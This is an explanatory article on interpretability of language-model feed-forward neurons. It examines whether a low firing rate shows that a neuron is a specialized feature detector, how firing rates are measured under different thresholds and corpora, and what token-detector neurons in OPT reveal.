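# Does a low firing rate show that a language model neuron is a specialized feature detector?

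## What firing rate, specialization and general computation mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. Feed-forward layers, or multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each token separately. When interpretability researchers refer to a language model's neurons, they usually mean the units in these feed-forward layers. Each layer has thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per token.

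Many language model neurons are active on only a small share of tokens, perhaps one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Researchers often conclude that such a neuron detects one specific thing, such as a word, a phrase or a language, and takes no part in general computation. The dispute over this conclusion is partly about evidence and partly about vocabulary, because "sparse", "specialized" and "general" all have more than one meaning in the literature.

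### A neuron step by step

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the stream as the communication channel between layers.

In its simplest form an MLP neuron has a vector of input weights *w*, a single number *b* (the bias) and a vector of output weights *v*. Given the normalized residual stream *x*, it computes:

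- pre-activation: *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*
- activation: *a* = σ(*z*), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function
- contribution to the residual stream: *a* times *v*

The product *w* · *x* is large when *x* points in a similar direction to *w*, so the input weights determine what activates the neuron. The bias *b* sets how large *w* · *x* must be for *z* to rise above zero, so a neuron with a strongly negative bias will seldom be active. The output vector *v* is the same for every input, and the activation only sets how much of it is added to the residual stream. A layer's output is the sum of these contributions from all its neurons, plus a constant. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) examined T5-Base, a Google language model in which each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

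When σ is the older ReLU function, it returns *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise, so a silent neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) relied on this in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, their study of OPT, a family of ReLU models. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU that multiplies *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. At *z* = 2 it gives about 1.95, close to ReLU's 2, but at *z* = −1 it gives about −0.16, where ReLU gives 0.

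Most recent models use gated units instead. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind, with Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron has two vectors on the input side, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out. Leaving biases aside, its activation is

*a* = Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*), where Swish(*t*) = *t* / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

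If the gate product is 2, Swish gives about 1.76. If the other product is 3, the activation is about 5.3, and the neuron strongly adds its output vector. If the other product is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts the same vector just as strongly. A single firing rate can therefore count contexts in which the neuron has opposite effects.

Gated units also have no clear boundary between active and silent. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that modern models have many activations near zero but no mechanism that produces exact zeros. A researcher has to choose a threshold for counting a SwiGLU neuron as silent, and the measured firing rate depends on that threshold.

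### Firing rate and population sparsity

A neuron fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, which is zero for a ReLU neuron. Its activation frequency, or firing rate, is the share of tokens in a corpus on which it fires. Population sparsity is the share of a layer's neurons that do not fire on a given token. People use "sparse" for both a low firing rate and high population sparsity, so the two are easy to confuse.

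The table shows an invented layer of four neurons on a text of five tokens.

| Neuron | Well | , | she | was | late | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fires | fires | fires | fires | fires | 100% |
| B | fires | silent | fires | fires | silent | 60% |
| C | silent | fires | silent | silent | silent | 20% |
| D | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires | 20% |
| Population sparsity | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | |

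Ten of the twenty cells contain a firing, so the average firing rate across rows is 50%, and the average share of neurons active per token, taken across columns, is also 50%. The two averages must be equal because they count the same cells, but the spread around each average can differ. In the table, population sparsity is the same on every token, while firing rates range from 20% to 100%. The ten firings could also be distributed almost evenly, with two neurons firing on three tokens each and two firing on two each, without changing the bottom row.

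If 3% of a layer's neurons are active on the average token, the average firing rate is 3%, but individual neurons can fire at very different rates. The average would also be 3% if 3% of the neurons were always on and the rest were dead, meaning that they never fired on the test corpus. Li and colleagues raised this possibility about T5-Base and ruled it out by counting how often each neuron fired on 409,600 tokens. In the first encoder layer, a few neurons fired on around half of the tokens and about 93.5% fired on less than a tenth of them. None was dead, and 99% fired on more than 1% of the tokens.

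Llama-2-7B has a different profile. In *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) counted a neuron as active on a token if its activation was among the 1,000 largest in the layer by magnitude. This rule makes population sparsity identical on every token, but firing rates still differed between neurons. Most neurons had low rates, with a peak near 7%, while a subset had rates approaching 100%.

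Neuroscientists studying vision had drawn the same distinction by 2001, using the terms lifetime sparseness (how one cell responds across many stimuli) and population sparseness (how few cells respond to one stimulus). In simulated codes for natural images, they found that the usual measure of lifetime sparseness was uncorrelated with population sparseness.

### Selectivity, coverage and base rate

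A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a comma" or "this text is German". Measuring how well a neuron tracks a feature requires two numbers, and interpreting them requires a third.

Take a corpus of 10,000 tokens, 500 of them commas, and a neuron that fires on 400 tokens, 360 of which are commas. The base rate of the feature, the share of tokens on which it is present, is 5%. The neuron's firing rate is 4%. Its selectivity, the share of its firings that fall on commas, is 360 out of 400, or 90%. Its coverage, the share of commas on which it fires, is 360 out of 500, or 72%. Statisticians know selectivity as precision and coverage as recall. One equation links all four quantities:

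firing rate × selectivity = base rate × coverage

Both sides equal the share of all tokens that are commas and make the neuron fire, which is 3.6% here. If selectivity and coverage are both 100%, the firing rate equals the base rate, so a perfect comma detector fires as often as commas occur. A detector need not fire rarely, since a perfect detector of German fires on a third of the tokens in a corpus that is one-third German.

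A neuron whose firing is unrelated to commas could have the same 4% firing rate as the good detector. About 20 of its 400 firings would land on commas by chance, a selectivity of 5%, which is the base rate. A low firing rate does limit coverage, however. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens can respond to at most a fifth of the commas in this corpus, no matter how selective it is.

A specialized detector, in the sense required for the inference, has high selectivity and high coverage for one feature. Voita and colleagues used a two-sided test of this kind, which did not require a low firing rate, to find neurons that detect particular tokens. They took neurons that one to five tokens could account for, kept the tokens on which the neuron fired at least 95% of the time, and required that those tokens together make up at least 95% of its firings.

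Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a neuron with high selectivity but low coverage may respond to a narrower feature than the one being tested, such as French nouns when the researcher was looking for French. A neuron with low selectivity but high coverage may respond to a broader feature, or to several different things. Both scores depend on which feature the researcher chose to test.

### Monosemantic, polysemantic, specialized

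A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Gurnee and colleagues add that whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on what one counts as a single feature. Voita and colleagues list a neuron that fires on "school", "schools" and "schooling" with various capitalizations, and few people would object to calling that one feature. A neuron that fires on a long list of unrelated phrases is clearly polysemantic, but many cases could fall between these two.

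"Specialized" is the more ambiguous term. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses "selectivity" for how cleanly a neuron isolates a concept and "specialization" for the domain of text it belongs to, such as code or mathematics. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) defines specialization as how group-specific the hidden neurons are, and scores it separately from lifetime sparsity and the fraction of dead neurons.

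Others define specialization by a neuron's weights. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with one hidden layer on artificial data that fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. They called a neuron specialized if its input weights lined up closely with the directions relevant to a single cluster. They separately tested whether more than half of the neuron's activation energy (its mean squared activation, summed over the clusters) came from that cluster. In the GELU networks, about 78% of the neurons that mattered to the output were specialized by weight, but only 46% of those passed the activation test. With ReGLU, a gated unit built on ReLU, 44% were specialized by weight and 96% of those passed. These toy networks are far from a language model, but they show that a neuron can have weights tuned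 to one kind of input and still respond substantially to others.

### Two senses of "general"

"General computation" is work that is useful for many kinds of input, such as tracking position or adjusting the model's confidence in its prediction. The term makes it easy to confuse the range of inputs that activate a neuron with the range of inputs for which its function is useful.

A ReLU neuron that fires on 0.2% of tokens makes no direct contribution on the other 99.8%. A gated neuron that counts as silent still contributes a little, below the threshold the researcher chose. Low-rate neurons therefore cannot do work that requires a direct contribution on most tokens, but their few firings may be spread across every kind of text.

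A neuron can fire rarely and still respond to something that every text has. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that, across quite different kinds of data, fired only at the first few token positions. A neuron that fired only at the first four positions of a 2,048-token text would have a firing rate of about 0.2%. Judged by that rate alone, it would look like a detector for some rare word, but it responds to position, whether the text is an encyclopedia article or a computer program.

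Such a neuron still seems to be a specialized detector, since "this token is among the first four" is a feature and the neuron has high selectivity and coverage for it. The same neuron can also be general, because "detector" describes what activates a neuron, while "general" describes what its output is used for. It can also affect later tokens on which it doesn't fire, because attention layers carry information forward from earlier tokens.

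A high firing rate also does not show that a neuron performs general computation. On an entirely German corpus, a neuron that specializes in detecting German would fire nearly all the time.

### The inference and three accounts of rare firing

The usual argument is that a neuron that fires on very few tokens responds to something specific, and so is not part of the model's general machinery. Pei and colleagues base an engineering method on a version of this argument. They sort a layer's neurons by firing rate and put the most frequently active ones into a "shared" group that always runs, because they think these neurons "capture common knowledge". They cluster the rest into specialized groups that run only when a router selects them. But firing rates measure how often neurons are active, not whether they hold common knowledge. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) likewise discusses sparse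 activation as part of the case for functional specialization, which it defines as each parameter being responsible for one specific function. It starts from population sparsity, the small number of neurons active on each input, so the argument needs an extra step to support a conclusion about any single neuron.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) examines neurons that recur in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. These neurons typically have large negative biases, low firing rates, and pre-activations that are usually negative but occasionally very high. The paper remarks that one would expect this of monosemantic neurons. Inferring monosemanticity from rare firing reverses this expectation, and requires knowing how many other kinds of neuron fire rarely.

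Rare firing has three competing interpretations. The detector account is that a neuron fires rarely because it responds to one uncommon feature. The training account is that low rates result largely from how networks learn and how engineers build them. Li and colleagues lean toward this account because they found sparse activation even in image models trained on random labels. The mixing account, which draws on *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), is that a network with more features than neurons may represent several uncommon features with one neuron, which can then fire rarely and still be polysemantic.

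The detector and mixing accounts cannot both be true of the same neuron. The training account is compatible with either, since it explains why a neuron is usually silent but not what makes it fire.

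## How activation frequency is measured over a test corpus

To measure a neuron's firing rate, a researcher chooses some text, runs the model on it, records the neuron's activation on each token, and counts how many activations exceed a threshold. Each step involves a choice, and some of these choices can change the result tenfold.

### From text to a count

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and the researcher cuts the resulting sequence into contexts, which are stretches short enough for the model to process in one forward pass. A forward pass is a run from input to output that leaves the weights unchanged. During each pass, the researcher's code reads every neuron's activation at every token position.

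Saving every activation would be impractical. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so a sample of 100 million tokens produces almost ten trillion activations, or about 20 terabytes at two bytes each. Measuring firing rates requires only one running count per neuron. The code can compare each activation with the threshold as the model computes it, add one to the neuron's count if the activation exceeds the threshold, and then discard the activation. Dividing each final count by the number of tokens gives the neuron's firing rate. Voita and colleagues saved more memory by loading one layer of the model at a time, which let them measure the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT on a single GPU.

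Three studies that measured firing rates in this way made quite different choices:

| | Voita and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | OPT, 125 million to 66 billion parameters | T5-Base | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M |
| Nonlinearity | ReLU | ReLU | GELU |
| Text | Encyclopedia articles, mathematics, code, online discussions | Web pages | Test portion of the Pile, a collection of many kinds of text |
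| Tokens | Over 20 million for dead neurons, over 5 million elsewhere | 409,600 | 100 million |
| Criterion for firing | Activation is not zero | Activation is above zero | Activation is above zero |

Voita and colleagues wanted varied text because a neuron that never fires on encyclopedia articles might still respond to computer code. When they looked for dead neurons, they enlarged the sample and added European Parliament proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange questions.

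Li and colleagues measured activation rates on 800 examples of 512 tokens from C4, the web corpus on which they trained their T5 models. They kept the format of T5's training task, span corruption, in which the model restores passages missing from the input, so the rates describe text with gaps in it. In a separate comparison, the share of active neurons in each layer was almost the same on training and evaluation text. Using training text therefore probably did not distort the averages, although the rates of individual neurons could still differ.

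The GPT-2 figures come from the study of universal neurons by Gurnee and colleagues. They use "activation sparsity" for the share of activations above zero, so a neuron with high sparsity in their paper fires often. Most other authors use "sparsity" in the opposite sense.

### What counts as active

Zero is the obvious threshold for a ReLU neuron, because a neuron at zero contributes nothing. To keep this threshold in their experiments on image models, Li and colleagues replaced the usual GELU with ReLU. Accuracy on a large image classification task fell only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

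GELU is positive exactly when the pre-activation is positive, so the criterion that Gurnee and colleagues used counts a neuron as firing whenever its pre-activation is above zero. But a GELU neuron can still contribute when its pre-activation is below zero. At a pre-activation of −0.75, the activation is about −0.17, and the neuron subtracts a little of its output vector while counting as not firing. At 0.1, the activation is about 0.05, and the neuron counts as firing although its contribution is less than a third as large.

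Suppose a neuron's pre-activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. They exceed 0 on 15.9% of tokens and exceed 1 on 2.3%. Counting every activation with a magnitude above 0.1 gives about 59%, because many of the neuron's small negative activations are included. All three figures describe the same neuron on the same text, but most readers would consider only 2.3% to be rare firing.

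A normal distribution is a reasonable model of the pre-activations of many real neurons. Gurnee and colleagues measured the skew (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of each neuron's pre-activations. Neurons that did not recur across copies of GPT-2 usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, the values for a normal distribution.

The threshold matters much less for a neuron with two clearly separate states. If pre-activations cluster tightly around −3 on 99% of tokens and around 4 on the remaining 1%, any threshold between −1 and 2 gives a firing rate of about 1%. A researcher can check for this by computing the rate at several thresholds. If the rate hardly changes, "active" describes a real division in the neuron's behavior, whereas a large change means the rate mostly reflects the choice of threshold.

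### Gated neurons

Researchers can apply an activation threshold to a SwiGLU neuron's gate value, Swish(*w*_gate · *x*), to its second value, *w*_in · *x*, or to their product. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used only the gate value, counting a neuron as active when it was above zero. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of models that process speech, uses the same rule.

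The gate rule is easy to interpret because Swish is positive exactly when *w*_gate · *x* is positive. But it ignores the second value, so it counts a neuron with a positive gate value as active even if the second value is near zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing.

Applying "above zero" to the whole product is worse. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with gated neurons, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the second value is negative about as often as positive when the gate is open. The rule would miss around half of the strong activations. It would also count many weak ones, because a closed gate gives a slightly negative value, and two negative numbers have a positive product. If the gate is open on 10% of tokens and the second value is positive half the time regardless of the gate, the product is positive with the gate open on 5% of all tokens and with the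 gate closed on another 45%. The product rule then gives a firing rate of 50%, compared with 10% under the gate rule.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) avoids the problem with signs by using the magnitude of the product. It averages the magnitudes instead of counting firings, so it needs no threshold. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) records how often a neuron's value is among the top 1% in its layer. The average frequency across neurons is therefore always 1%, and the results can only show which neurons reach the top 1% more often than others.

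Firing rates under the gate rule can be high. Kargaran and colleagues measured each neuron's rate separately on English and 11 programming languages, and the 95th percentile of these rates was 53.1% in CodeLlama 7B and 55.4% in Llama 3.1 8B. In the first encoder layer of T5, about 6.5% of neurons fired on more than 10% of tokens. The models, texts and criteria all differ, so the gap does not show that Llama neurons are less specialized.

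### Thresholds based on magnitude

Measuring a firing rate requires a magnitude threshold, and gated neurons have no natural one. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron's activations form a sharp peak at zero with long tails on both sides, and *Prox* found a similar shape in a layer of Qwen3-8B. Both papers compare the shape to a Laplace distribution, in which the share of values with a magnitude above *t* is e^(−*t*/*b*), where *b* sets the width. A threshold of *b* gives a firing rate of 37%, 2*b* gives 14% and 3*b* gives 5%. The curve has no gap, so the rate falls smoothly as the threshold rises.

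One way to set the threshold is to find which activations can be removed with little effect on the model's predictions. Prox tested this by keeping only the largest activations by magnitude in each layer. With the smallest 70% removed, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3% in most of the models tested.

Szatkowski and colleagues, who studied Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, used a rule called top-p. For each token, it keeps the largest activations until their magnitudes add up to a chosen share *p* of the layer's total. Suppose a layer has six neurons with activations of 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. The magnitudes add up to 10, so with *p* = 80% only the first two neurons count as active. If the activations on another token are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 5 and the first four neurons count as active. A neuron's firing rate under top-p therefore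 depends partly on the other activations in the layer, since an activation of 1 counts as active on the second token but not on the first.

They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept at least 99% of its performance across nine tasks. When they applied the rule to the full product, this "critical sparsity" rose from 50% in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 74% in the 27-billion-parameter one. When they applied it to the gate value alone, the figures were 23% and 53%. At these critical sparsities, the average neuron in the largest model would have a firing rate of 26% measured by the full product and 47% measured by the gate value.

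Critical sparsity also varied from task to task, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text may be too high for another. Some models produce a few enormous activations. When these account for most of a layer's total magnitude, top-p leaves almost every other neuron below the cut. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect these activations explain some unusually high sparsity values in the largest Gemma model, and warn that they could make thresholds unstable on unfamiliar text.

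### Thresholds based on output error

A neuron's contribution depends on both the magnitude of its activation and the length of its output vector. A small activation with a long output vector can change the residual stream more than a large activation with a short one. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore favored a threshold based on the error from leaving neurons out. They call the measure CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation", and credit it to earlier work by Zhang and colleagues.

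Let *n*_i be the vector that neuron *i* adds to the residual stream on a given token, and let *D* be the set of neurons whose vectors are shorter than some threshold ε. Then

CETT = ‖sum of *n*_i over the neurons in *D*‖ / ‖sum of *n*_i over all neurons‖

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Suppose four neurons add (3, 0), (0, 4), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Together they add (3.3, 4.4), which has a length of 5.5. Leaving out the last two removes (0.3, 0.4), which has a length of 0.5, so the error is 0.5 / 5.5, or about 9%. If the last two vectors were (0.3, 0) and (−0.3, 0), they would cancel and the error would be zero. A neuron can therefore count as silent while adding something to the residual stream, provided that the combined effect of all the omitted neurons is small.

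A researcher fixes the acceptable error and searches for the value of ε that produces it in each layer. The threshold can therefore differ between layers, which is useful because their activations have different scales. Luo and colleagues chose the acceptable error by increasing it until perplexity on a validation set had risen by 1%. They call the resulting measure CETT-PPL-1%.

In tests on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, CETT gave lower perplexity than simpler rules for a given share of active neurons. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, CETT-PPL-1% reduced the share of active neurons by 61% compared with counting every non-zero activation. Most firings in that model were therefore so weak that removing them all together barely harmed its predictions. ReLU makes it clear whether a neuron is at zero, but a non-zero activation may still be unimportant.

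The nonlinearity made a large difference under this measure. Extrapolating to unlimited training data, Luo and colleagues estimated that 6% to 8% of neurons would be active on the average token in their ReLU models, compared with 38% to 41% in otherwise similar models with SiLU (also called Swish).

CETT suits its original purpose of speeding up models by skipping neurons, but is less suitable for judging a single neuron. The 1% tolerance is an average over the validation text. If a neuron's weak firings affect predictions only on rare text, ignoring them will hardly change that average. The effect of a given tolerance also depends on the task. When Luo and colleagues let perplexity rise by 10%, average scores fell by 0.45 points on commonsense reasoning and by 3.64 points on reading comprehension.

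Under any of these criteria, a firing rate counts how often activations pass a threshold and ignores how far they exceed it. Rare activations can still be responsible for a large share of what a layer does. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that in a SwiGLU model with only nine million parameters, gate inputs above about 0.88 made up 2.7% of the total but accounted for 33.7% of the gates' output energy (the sum of the squared gate outputs).

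### Sampling error and dead neurons

Even with a fixed criterion, the measured rate only estimates the rate on all text of the same kind. The estimate is very good when firings are common. If a neuron fires on 1% of tokens and the tokens are independent, a sample of 409,600 tokens gives a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points.

When a neuron fires rarely, the precision of its measured rate depends on the number of firings observed. The relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, so 100 firings give an error of about 10%. Reaching that precision for a neuron that fires once per million tokens would take a sample of 100 million tokens, the size Gurnee and colleagues used. The least active neuron that Li and colleagues found in T5's first layer fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or about four times in their sample. A 95% confidence interval for its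 true rate runs from about 0.0003% to 0.0025%, almost a tenfold range.

If a neuron never fires in the test corpus, a researcher can only put an upper bound on its firing rate. If a neuron fires on a share *p* of tokens, the chance that it stays silent on *N* independent tokens is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*pN*). This chance falls to 5% when *pN* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*N*. For 20 million tokens, the bound is about 1.5 in 10 million.

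| Independent tokens | 95% upper bound after no firings | Chance that a neuron firing once per million tokens looks dead |
|---|---|---|
| 409,600 | 7.3 per million | 66% |
| 5 million | 0.6 per million | 0.7% |
| 20 million | 0.15 per million | about 2 in a billion |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | practically zero |

The bound applies to one neuron at a time. If 10,000 neurons each fired on an average of 1.5 in 10 million tokens, about 500 of them would look dead in a sample of 20 million. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that their dead neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

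A single firing shows that a neuron is not dead, but no sample can prove that a neuron would never fire. The finding that T5's first layer has no dead neurons is therefore secure despite the small sample. Voita and colleagues found many dead neurons in OPT, and this difference must come from the models or the text rather than sample size, since their sample was about 50 times larger and gave each neuron more chances to fire.

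These calculations assume independent tokens, but words recur within documents. An article about a chemical may name it 20 times, while thousands of other articles never mention it. Suppose a neuron responds only to that chemical's name, and the sample's 20 million tokens come from 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The sample then has only 20,000 independent chances to include the topic. If the neuron never fires, the upper bound on the share of documents that activate it is 3 in 20,000. At 20 firings per relevant document, that is 3 firings per million tokens, or 20 times the bound for independent tokens.

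Likewise, a topic absent from all 800 examples in the T5 sample could still appear in up to 0.4% of similar examples. For neurons that do fire, a researcher can account for repetition by resampling whole documents instead of single tokens when estimating the error. Reporting how many documents contained a firing also helps, because 50 firings in one article are much weaker evidence about a neuron's overall rate than 50 firings in 50 articles.

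### The mix of text

A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for an unusual choice of text. A neuron's overall firing rate is the average of its rates on each kind of text, weighted by each kind's share of the corpus. If a neuron fires on 30% of German tokens and never on anything else, the same neuron will have a rate of 0.3% in a corpus that is 1% German, 10% in one that is one-third German and 30% in one that is entirely German.

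The mix also affects which text accounts for most of a neuron's firings. Suppose the neuron also fires on 0.5% of non-German tokens. In the corpus that is 1% German, its overall rate is about 0.8%, and only 38% of its firings are on German. If half of the corpus is German, the rate is about 15%, and 98% of the firings are on German. A researcher could describe this neuron as unspecialized or as almost exclusively German, depending on the corpus.

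Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that always activate on non-English text, and one that activates in medical contexts such as abstracts of medical papers. How often such a neuron activates on the Pile depends heavily on how much non-English or medical text its compilers included.

Reporting a separate rate for each kind of text solves much of this problem. Kargaran and colleagues did this to find neurons specific to particular languages, using up to 50,000 code files or Wikipedia articles per language. Luo and colleagues also plotted firing rates separately for four datasets, and acknowledge that any sparsity measure based on a validation set is sensitive to the data in it.

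### First tokens, padding and context length

Many models receive a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Voita and colleagues excluded this token when they searched for neurons that detect particular tokens, because it caused most of the activations of many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons in GPT-2 that respond to the beginning of a sequence.

Including the beginning marker can considerably change the measured rate of a rarely firing neuron. Suppose a neuron always fires on the marker and on one in 10,000 other tokens. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, the marker makes up about 0.05% of tokens, so the neuron's rate is about 0.06% with the marker and 0.01% without it. Cutting the same text into contexts of 512 tokens makes the marker four times as common and more than triples the rate with the marker, to about 0.2%.

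Padding can lower the measured rate instead. Researchers often process several texts together and add meaningless tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If a text has 400 real tokens and 112 padding tokens, and a neuron never fires on the padding, counting all 512 positions understates its rate by 22%. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* excludes padding from its averages for each text.

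Context length especially affects the measured rate of neurons that respond to position. A neuron that fires on the first 512 positions of every context has a rate of 25% when contexts are 2,048 tokens long and 100% when they are 512. The model also has less preceding text at early positions, which may affect neurons that depend on the topic or on an earlier phrase. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used only tokens from the second half of each context to avoid effects specific to short contexts.

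To find neurons that respond to position, Voita and colleagues computed a separate firing rate at each of the 2,048 positions. They measured the mutual information between position and firing, which is how much knowing the position helps to predict whether the neuron fires, and selected neurons that scored above 0.05. This cutoff excludes neurons that fire very rarely. A neuron that always fires at the first four positions and never elsewhere depends completely on position, yet it scores only about 0.014 (using natural logarithms), because it fires on just 0.2% of tokens and so is already easy to predict without knowing the position.

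### What to report with a firing rate

Anyone who reports a firing rate should state which quantity they compared with the threshold, where they set the threshold, and how much the rate changes at other reasonable thresholds. They should also describe the corpus, including its mix of text and the number of tokens and documents, and state the context length and how they treated the first token and padding. For a neuron that rarely fires, the number of firings is more informative than the percentage alone, because it indicates how precise the estimate is.

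A full report for a hypothetical SwiGLU neuron might read: "The magnitude of the gated product exceeded 0.5 on 312 of 20 million tokens, in 41 of 20,000 documents. Of these firings, 290 were in German text, which made up 1% of the corpus. We used contexts of 2,048 tokens and excluded the first token and padding. At a threshold of 0.25, the neuron fired 1,150 times." Reporting only the 0.0016% rate would leave out that all the firings came from 41 documents and that halving the threshold almost quadrupled the rate.

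## The case that rarely firing neurons are specialized detectors

Most words are rare, and so are most names, topics and programming idioms. A neuron that detects one of them perfectly fires exactly as often as the feature occurs, so a model that dedicates neurons to such features will have many neurons that almost never fire. Everyone in the dispute can accept this, because it follows from the definitions. According to the detector account, this is also the main reason rarely firing neurons exist, so a researcher who finds one can presume that it is a detector.

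### Why a rare feature needs a quiet neuron

Even when a feature is absent, the product *w* · *x* varies from token to token, because the residual stream also carries everything else that earlier layers have written to it. Suppose that *w* · *x* follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its mean is 0 on tokens without the feature and 8 on tokens with it. Suppose also that the feature is present on one token in 1,000. The bias then determines how well a ReLU neuron detects it:

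| Bias | Firing rate | Selectivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.4% | 4% | almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.23% | 43% | almost 100% |
| −4 | 0.10% | 97% | almost 100% |
| −5 | 0.10% | almost 100% | 99.9% |

Tokens without the feature outnumber tokens with it by 999 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms swamps the real detections. At a bias of −2, the neuron catches practically every occurrence of the feature, but 96% of its firings are mistakes. If the feature were present on 10% of tokens, the same bias would give a selectivity of 83%. The rarer the feature, the more negative the bias has to be. (A layer without biases can produce the same offset if all its inputs share a constant component and *w* points away from it.)

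Giving a feature its own neuron also keeps its effect separate from those of other features. A neuron adds the same output vector whatever made it fire, so two features that share a neuron also share its effect. Voita and colleagues list a neuron in OPT-66B that fires on forms of "weather" and makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word. Another fires on forms of "school" and promotes "district", "girl" and "boy". If one neuron fired on both words and promoted both sets of next words, every mention of the weather would make "district" more likely, and some other neuron would have to correct the error.

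The detector account offers a mechanism and a reason for it, and it explains why large negative biases and low firing rates should go together. But a low firing rate does not by itself show that a neuron is a specialized detector. In the table, the neuron with a bias of −3 fires on only 0.23% of tokens, yet more than half of its firings are false alarms.

### Token detectors in OPT

Some of the clearest evidence for dedicated neurons comes from OPT, a family of language models that Meta released in 2022. Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model were dead. Larger models had more dead neurons than smaller ones, and their living neurons fired less often (the 350-million-parameter version, which has no dead neurons, is an exception). This sparsity appeared only in the first half of the network, while practically every neuron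 in the second half was alive. The layers with the most dead neurons were also those whose living neurons fired least often.

To find out what the living neurons in the first half respond to, they counted how many different tokens it takes to account for 95% of each neuron's firings. The number was lower in larger models, and in the largest models it was between one and five for a substantial proportion of these neurons.

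That count measures only selectivity. A neuron that fires on "school" only when the previous word is "high" responds to just one token, but it misses most occurrences of that token. The two-sided 95% test excludes such neurons because it also requires high coverage. In OPT-66B, 5,351 neurons pass this test, and they are specialized detectors by any reasonable standard.

OPT-66B has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, or about 2.36 million neurons. The 5,351 detectors make up 0.23% of these and 0.45% of the neurons in the first half of the network. Even if 70% of the neurons in that half were dead, the detectors would be only about 1.5% of the neurons there that fire at all.

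The true number of detectors is surely higher than 5,351, because the test is narrow. A detector of German or of legal language would fail it, because it would fire on far more than five tokens. Voita and colleagues ran a similar test for three-token phrases, allowing up to 50 phrases per neuron, and again found more detectors in larger models. These results show that detectors exist, but they don't show what the other 99.8% of the neurons are.

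The test also doesn't use the firing rate. One detector in OPT-66B responds to "he", "him" and "himself", which are far more common in English than "weather". This neuron and the "weather" detector both pass because their firings match their tokens, but sorting neurons by firing rate would put them far apart.

Different layers mostly detect different tokens. In OPT-66B, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the model's vocabulary. This is hard to explain as an accident of training, because we would then expect to find detectors for the same common tokens in layer after layer.

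### Few patterns, many neurons

Voita and colleagues attribute the difference between the two halves of the network to the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly process shallow patterns such as words and short phrases. In their view, there are few enough of these for individual patterns to have their own neurons. Later layers process meaning and reasoning, where fine-grained concepts far outnumber neurons, so most concepts have to share neurons. A larger model has more neurons for the same shallow patterns, which would explain why sparsity increases with size. The researchers say a few specialized neurons may also exist in later layers, and cite earlier work that found neurons tied to particular facts in BERT, an older Google language model.

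This explanation fits the main observations in OPT. Detectors, dead neurons and low firing rates all occur in the same layers, and all become more common in larger models. However, the explanation came after the observations, and the paper did not test it by, for example, training a model of the same width on text with a larger vocabulary. Nobody has independently measured the number of concepts in a layer either, so the ratio can be adjusted to fit whatever firing rates a model has.

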